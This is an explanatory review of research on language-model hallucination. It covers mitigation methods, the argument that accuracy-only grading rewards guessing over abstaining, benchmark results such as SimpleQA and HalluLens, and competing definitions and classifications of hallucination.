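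Inference-time intervention changes a model's internal activity without retraining the whole model. Researchers at Harvard trained simple classifiers to recognize true answers from the activations of a model's attention heads. The classifiers were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's answers, which suggests that the activations contained information that the answers did not reflect. The researchers selected the heads with the most accurate classifiers and shifted their activations in the "true" direction each time the model generated a word. According to the survey, this raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a small chatbot, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Both results concern models from 2022 and 2023, so they do not show how often current models hallucinate.

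Contrastive decoding compares two sets of word probabilities. DoLa compares those from a late layer of the network with those from an earlier one, because factual knowledge tends to emerge in the later layers. Context-aware decoding compares the model's predictions with and without the source, so it directly counters parametric knowledge that overrides the input. In one setting, it squares each word's probability given the source and divides the result by the word's probability without the source.

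Suppose a model is about to state Houston's losses. It gives "5" and "4" probabilities of 0.5 each with the table, and 0.2 and 0.8 without it. Squaring each probability with the table and dividing by the one without it gives 0.25/0.2 = 1.25 for "5" and 0.25/0.8 = 0.3125 for "4". After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so the model now favors "5", the number in the table.

In chain-of-verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them separately and then revises the draft. A draft biography of Doug Sheehan might lead to the question "Where was Doug Sheehan born?" Leaving the draft out of the prompt when the model answers this question prevents the model from copying the draft. However, if the model has not learned his birthplace, the draft and the later answer may both be wrong.

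Retrieval can supply such missing facts. Kurt Shuster and colleagues found that it substantially reduced hallucination in conversation, but in their 2024 chapter Ji and coauthors also cite researchers who found the benefit inconsistent. A question may not match the way the database stores the answer, and the model may override what it retrieves. One system, MixAlign, rephrases the question to fit the database and asks the user for clarification if necessary.

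### Rewards for guessing

At the end of the chapter, Ji and colleagues ask whether there is a lower bound on hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives one for base models, which have only been pretrained. *Nature* published a version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

They compare generating true statements with recognizing them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. They turn the language model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. They then test the classifier on a mixture of half valid training statements and half random errors. If m is its misclassification rate, the share of errors in the model's own output is at least

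2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the shares of training text and model output that lie above the threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could fit its training text better by rescaling its probabilities.

The proof considers both kinds of misclassification:

1. If the classifier accepts k errors, the model generates each of them with a probability above 1/|E|. Together they make up at least k/|E| of its output, which is the classifier's failure rate on the errors.
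2. If the classifier rejects some valid training statements, a similar share of the model's output must lie below the threshold, give or take δ. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, so the rest consists of errors.

Adding the two failure rates gives 2m, because each half of the test counts equally, and rearranging the result gives the bound.

If a model knows nothing about a person's birthday, all 365 dates look equally likely, and any date it names is almost certainly wrong. Facts that appear only once in the training data indicate how many others are missing altogether. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least about 20% of them. This result extends one in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or answers such as "I don't know".

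The bound holds even if the training data contains no errors, so faulty data cannot be the only cause. *ToTTo* supported a similar conclusion with experiments. But source-reference divergence can still matter. If E includes every unfaithful sentence, WikiBio violates the assumption of error-free data, and Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors in such cases.

Further training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading. The survey doesn't list this incentive among its causes, although its 2024 chapter calls for models that can say "I don't know".

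They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. For t = 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 3, although the 2025 paper says 2. With a penalty of 3, the expected score for answering at 60% confidence is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer.

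OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column shows what they would score if each error cost one point:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

Accuracy alone would rank o4-mini first, even though it makes almost three times as many errors. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that grading caused the difference.

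That is also the main gap in the theory. Vempala, one of its coauthors, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 paper names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but does not separate them experimentally. An experiment could do this by comparing questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer, since the model would know equally little in both cases but the honest response would differ.

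*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive explanation more broadly. It argues that a language model can only generate text, so it cannot choose to withhold an answer instead of guessing, and incentives affect only the style of what it writes. But "I don't know" is also text, and the SimpleQA results show that models can differ greatly in how often they produce it. Whether a model recognizes the limits of its knowledge is a separate question.

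Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that some hallucination will always remain and that grading makes it worse. Kalai and colleagues counter earlier such claims with the example of a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". This program would never hallucinate, but it would be much less useful than a chatbot, so the practical question is how many answers a model must give up to avoid errors.

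### Search, reasoning and training to abstain

Kalai and colleagues accept that search and retrieval reduce hallucination, but their argument about grading still applies when a search finds nothing useful, because a model that gets no credit for abstaining still scores better on average by guessing. Search may also do little to reduce intrinsic hallucinations, such as miscounting the letters in a word the user supplied.

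Reasoning can help with errors such as miscounting letters. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and found one. But R1 invented a title for Kalai's dissertation when it had no web access. Reasoning helps a model work out an answer from information it has, but it cannot supply an arbitrary fact that the model never learned.

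The training of reasoning models may encourage guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines a common method that rewards a model for correct answers to mathematics problems. Because the model gets no reward for declining to answer, it learns to always produce a number, and the paper argues that this habit carries over to questions the model should decline. Training with human feedback succeeded with InstructGPT but can have a similar drawback. *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that it can make a model's language more overconfident.

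One response is to reward abstention directly. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), researchers gave models some credit for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. If the reward is too large, training gives a model little incentive to attempt difficult questions.

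Penalizing errors can also stall training, a problem that *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) addresses. Many current methods generate several answers to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If the model abstains every time, all its answers receive the same score, so the comparison does nothing to make it start answering again.

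## How later research used and changed the survey's ideas

Someone who asks a chatbot when the latest Summer Olympics took place usually provides no text besides the question. Under the survey's original definition, even the right answer would then be an extrinsic hallucination, because it can't be verified from the question alone.

Ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023) posted *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity*. Eight of the paper's 13 authors had worked on the survey. The team tested ChatGPT on 23 datasets and reported that it produced more extrinsic hallucinations, which came from its parametric knowledge because it had no external knowledge base to consult.

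### Two standards in one definition

In their 2024 chapter on LLMs, Ji and colleagues count both the input and world knowledge as "fact", so a departure from either is a hallucination. This makes the definition usable for questions asked without a source text, since a correct date no longer counts as a hallucination and a wrong one still does. Ji and colleagues add that LLM hallucination is mostly extrinsic.

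However, the change merges source knowledge and world knowledge, which the team had kept separate for clarity in the general part of the survey. Suppose an article gives the wrong year for a vaccine's approval. A summary that repeats the year conflicts with world knowledge, and one that corrects it conflicts with the source. Taken literally, the 2024 definition counts both summaries as hallucinations and gives no rule for choosing between them.

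The meaning of "extrinsic" also changes. In the LLM chapter, it mostly describes errors about the world, but such errors contradict world knowledge, so they would be intrinsic under the original wording. The survey's answer about the Sadducees raised the same difficulty.

### Rival classifications

Other researchers replaced the split. In November 2023, Lei Huang and colleagues posted a survey of their own that divides LLM hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness types. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, explain that Huang's team wanted a scheme to suit the versatility of LLMs, which do far more than the tasks in the 2022 survey. The subtypes are easiest to see with invented examples:

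| Type | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Factual contradiction | A chatbot gives the wrong year for the first Ebola vaccine |
| Factuality | Factual fabrication | It describes a bookstore that does not exist |
| Faithfulness | Instruction inconsistency | The user asks for a summary and gets a translation |
| Faithfulness | Context inconsistency | A report changes a record of 18-5 in the table to 18-4 |
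| Faithfulness | Logical inconsistency | The model adds 18 wins and 5 losses correctly, then concludes that the team played 22 games |

*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, instead divides hallucinations into three types: output that conflicts with the user's input, with what the model wrote earlier, or with world knowledge.

Ji and colleagues classified hallucinations by how a claim relates to one source, whereas Huang's and Zhang's teams classify them by which standard the claim violates. The second approach is probably more useful to a chatbot developer, because it shows whether to check an answer against the prompt or an encyclopedia. But neither team's scheme separates a summary that contradicts an article from one that only adds to it, which was the purpose of the original split.

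### The new meaning of "extrinsic"

Bang, Ji and Fung returned to the definition in *HalluLens*, this time with colleagues at Meta. They kept the survey's two terms but attached each to a standard of its own:

- An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, either because it contradicts the input or because the input does not support it.
- An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it.

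A false statement that agrees with the training data is then a factuality problem, not a hallucination. Bang and colleagues object that the schemes of Huang's and Zhang's teams mix the two. Judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, which can be hard to find or controversial, while judging hallucination requires only the material the model had access to. The remedies also differ. Declining to answer avoids a hallucination but doesn't give the model the missing fact, which retrieval can supply.

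This reclassifies some familiar cases. The 2024 chapter presents TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as a hallucination benchmark. A year later, Bang and colleagues called it a factuality benchmark, because models often learn these falsehoods from their training text. On that view, GPT-3's claim that global warming is a hoax was probably not a hallucination.

The new "intrinsic" type also includes much of what the survey called "extrinsic". The survey's example sentence about China's vaccine trials, which it classed as extrinsic, is intrinsic under the new definition because the input does not support it. If the training data does not support it either, the sentence fits both new definitions.

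### One answer under three definitions

*HalluLens* uses an example to show where the labels change. A user asks when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and a model with training data up to September 2023 answers that they were in Tokyo in 2021. This was false by December 2024, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer. The table compares this answer with two others.

| Answer in December 2024 | 2022 definition | 2024 definition | 2025 definition |
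|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, 2021 | Extrinsic hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination | Factual error, not a hallucination |
| Cape Town | Extrinsic hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination |
| Paris, 2024 | Extrinsic hallucination, though true | Not a hallucination | Depends on the training data |

The 2022 column treats the question as the source. The 2024 column uses the chapter's label for errors about the world. Under the 2025 definition, the Tokyo and Cape Town answers are classified differently because the training data supports Tokyo but not Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games. The Paris answer is harder to classify. Training data up to 2023 could include the plans for Paris but not the fact that the Games had taken place, and the definition does not specify whether a model may infer this from the plans.

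If the user had pasted in an article about the Paris Games and asked what it said, the Tokyo answer would be an intrinsic hallucination under the 2022 and 2025 definitions, and also a hallucination under the 2024 definition. Bang and colleagues also give a reverse case, in which a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. When asked where the Games took place according to the document, a model answers Paris. This is true but contradicts the input, so it is an intrinsic hallucination.

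The 2025 definition has a practical advantage because it separates errors that need different fixes. Correcting the Tokyo answer requires newer information, while correcting the Cape Town answer requires a model that can detect when it lacks the information to answer.

### What HalluLens measured

The benchmark does not search any model's training data. Bang and colleagues assume that the data includes Wikipedia and that it does not include names they have just made up. They built three tests of extrinsic hallucination on these assumptions:

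- PreciseWikiQA has 5,000 short questions, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. They come from 500 Wikipedia pages at each of ten levels of difficulty.
- LongWiki has 250 prompts that need at least a paragraph in reply. The scoring resembles that of *FActScore*, with Wikipedia as the knowledge source.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about things that do not exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica* or a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. A good model should not describe them.

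A program generates new questions for each evaluation so that developers cannot train on a fixed set. Over three runs, results on PreciseWikiQA had an average standard deviation of less than 1.01%.

Bang and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024, four of which are in the table. The first three columns of figures are for PreciseWikiQA. The last column is the share of invented names that each model treated as real, averaged over two sets of names.

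| Model | Refused to answer | Wrong when it answered | Correct, of all questions | Accepted invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 53% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 32% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 48% | 9% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 81% | 17% | 86% |

No single column ranks the models fairly. GPT-4o gave the most correct answers, but it also answered about 43% of all questions wrongly (it attempted 96% and got 45% of those wrong). The small Llama model had a slightly higher error rate when it answered, but it refused so many questions that it answered only about 8% of the total wrongly. Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user compared with no answer.

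GPT-4o again did best on LongWiki, where Wikipedia supported 71% of its claims, compared with 38% of Mistral Nemo's. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

For intrinsic hallucination, Bang and colleagues recommend existing tests. One of them, ANAH 2.0, labels unfaithful sentences as either contradictory or unverifiable, so the new intrinsic type includes both of the survey's original types. Another is a leaderboard for news summaries, where GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of only 1.5% in December 2024. The summaries and the Wikipedia questions differ too much in difficulty to compare directly, but the gap between 1.5% and 45% helps explain why researchers began to focus on questions without a source. Models still did badly on FaithEval, which includes documents that contradict common knowledge. They often answered from what they had learned in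 training instead, as in the Mars example.

The stand-ins for training data weaken the distinction that *HalluLens* is meant to enforce between hallucinations and factual errors. If a model repeats a mistake from another website in its training data, it has not hallucinated under the *HalluLens* definition. PreciseWikiQA would still count the answer as a hallucination, because it checks only against Wikipedia. In practice, the test measures factual accuracy on topics that the model's training data probably covers. This is narrower and fairer than asking about anything at all, but it does not establish what a particular model's training data supports.

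### Van Deemter's logical analysis

In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, van Deemter (2024) criticizes the original split between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. For programs that should express all the information in their input, he asks whether the output follows from the input and whether the input follows from the output. If neither follows, he also asks whether they contradict each other.

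In his first example, the input describes an Italian restaurant with low prices. In his second, it gives a temperature above 22°C.

| Relation | Restaurant | Temperature | Label in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows from the other | Affordable Italian restaurant | Above 22°C | Faithful |
| Output too weak | Italian restaurant | Above 21°C | None |
| Output too strong | Affordable veggie Italian restaurant | Above 23°C | Extrinsic |
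| Neither follows, but both can be true | Veggie restaurant | Below 25°C | Extrinsic |
| They contradict each other | Affordable Norwegian restaurant | Below 22°C | Intrinsic |

The survey gives the third and fourth rows the same label, although "affordable veggie Italian restaurant" only adds information, while "veggie restaurant" also omits the cuisine and the price. The second row has no label because the survey's definitions don't cover omissions. Ondřej Dušek and Zdeněk Kasner had separated hallucination from omission in 2020, but their scheme could not distinguish the fourth row from the fifth. Van Deemter's synthesis distinguishes all five rows.

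He also separates outputs that contradict themselves, such as "veggie steak restaurant". In classical logic, any input implies the negation of a self-contradiction, so the survey's definition would make this output an intrinsic hallucination, although the fault has nothing to do with the source.

One can defend the survey by applying its labels to individual claims. "Veggie" is then an extrinsic hallucination in both the third and fourth rows, and a separate measure, such as the slot error rate, can count the missing facts. Van Deemter also accepts that his full analysis applies only if a text should convey everything in its input, whereas a summary has to leave things out. But the criticism holds for data-to-text generation and translation, where an omission can mislead as badly as an invention. In one of his examples, a weather forecast does not mention a hurricane, so listeners conclude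 that none is coming.

He argues that veracity depends on the task, not on the kind of program that performs it. An LLM that summarizes an article has a source, just as an older summarizer does, so there is no reason to judge it by a different definition. An LLM that writes a political essay has no such source, and people may disagree about what is objectively true. This argument counts against the 2024 chapter, which broadens the definition for all LLMs.

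Van Deemter also considers treating all the data that shaped a response as its input, which is close to what *HalluLens* does a year later. Such data usually contains contradictions, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so every output would count as supported. Bang and colleagues avoid this by accepting any claim that some part of the training data supports. This standard is lenient, because a large collection of web pages contains support for many false claims.

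Even a perfect logical classification would not show how serious an error is. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, compares two mistakes in the summary of a medical consultation. Falsely reporting that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong care, while falsely reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting probably would not. Van Deemter likewise expects medical systems to need extra categories. Annotators could record severity alongside the survey's labels, but a hallucination rate alone does not show it.

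### No agreed definition

Literature reviews show that researchers have not settled on the survey's definition or any other. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched 14 databases for definitions and found inconsistent usage. Schmidtová and colleagues found similar variation among human evaluations.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they also polled, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. The 35% figure partly reflects the definition Kim and colleagues prefer, because a paper could define the term clearly by faithfulness to a source, as the survey does, and not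 be counted.

Kim and colleagues propose to reserve the word for confident errors and to divide these by what happens when someone rephrases the question or changes the model's settings:

- If at least one attempt produces the right answer, the error is a semantic illusion. The name comes from a question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two", although they know that it was Noah.
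- If every attempt fails and the model never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation.
- If every attempt fails but the model expresses doubt at least once, the case is not a hallucination.

They tried this on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. When the instructions also allowed "I don't know", the share of confabulations fell to 4% and the share of expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models often guess because nothing encourages them to abstain.

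Semantic illusions were also easier to repair than confabulations. Methods based on uncertainty estimates corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but less than 4% of the confabulations. Methods that added outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations. The survey's split cannot be used to predict which of these errors are easier to repair, because none of the questions comes with a source.

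A weakness of the test is that one correct answer among many attempts is enough to show that the model "has" the knowledge. In the median case, only 13% to 17% of the rephrased questions led to a correct answer, so some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

*HalluLens* and Kim's proposal add more definitions to a field that already had too many. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) instead asks researchers to state three things before they use the word "hallucination": the reference world that determines what is true, the inputs available to the model, and a policy for resolving conflicts between sources. For an AI agent that operates a website, for example, the reference world is the actual state of the page.

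This explains the problem with the survey's 2024 LLM chapter. The original definition has only one reference world, the source, so it needs no conflict policy. The LLM chapter has two reference worlds but no conflict policy, so neither summary of the article with the wrong year can satisfy its definition. Stating these choices would not make researchers agree, or make hallucination rates measured against different reference worlds comparable, but it would let readers see why the rates differ.

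### Objections to the word

Some critics want to drop the word "hallucination" because a language model does not perceive anything and so cannot hallucinate in the psychological sense. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for LLM users, summarizes a philosophical argument from 2024 that the word misdescribes the failure, because a model is indifferent to truth and does not misperceive it. Maleki and colleagues report concern about the term in medicine and list several alternatives. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication".

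The objection is a fair criticism of the metaphor, but it barely affects the survey's definition, which refers only to the relation between two texts. Replacing "hallucination" with "unfaithful output" throughout the survey would not change any of its classifications. Ji and colleagues note that computer vision researchers used the word earlier in a positive sense, for adding plausible detail to low-resolution images.

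The alternatives to "hallucination" also have problems. "Confabulation" is also a clinical term, for false accounts people give to fill gaps in memory without meaning to deceive. Kim and colleagues think it fits only errors that persist however one asks the question, so they keep "hallucination" as the general term. "Fabrication" suits an invented bookstore but not a digit miscopied from a table.

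### What later papers cite the survey for

Researchers cite the survey for different things. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), a study of how warnings affect people's reactions to false LLM answers, calls its definition "the most inclusive and standard", though the study used answers to questions rather than texts based on a source document. Kim and colleagues cite the survey for both the definition and the split, as the starting point from which later usage diverged. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* lists it among several existing surveys, none of which had reduced the phenomenon to a single definition.

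These examples show which ideas researchers repeat, but not whether the survey changed how anyone builds a system. Researchers also sometimes credit the survey with ideas it borrowed. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), for example, says Ji and colleagues first formulated the intrinsic/extrinsic distinction, which they took from earlier work on summarization.

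The same paper then uses the 2025 meanings in its experiments. It measures extrinsic hallucination with the three *HalluLens* tests and intrinsic hallucination with RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the unsupported words in answers based on retrieved documents. Under the definitions in the 2023 article, which the paper cites, many of those marked words would count as extrinsic.
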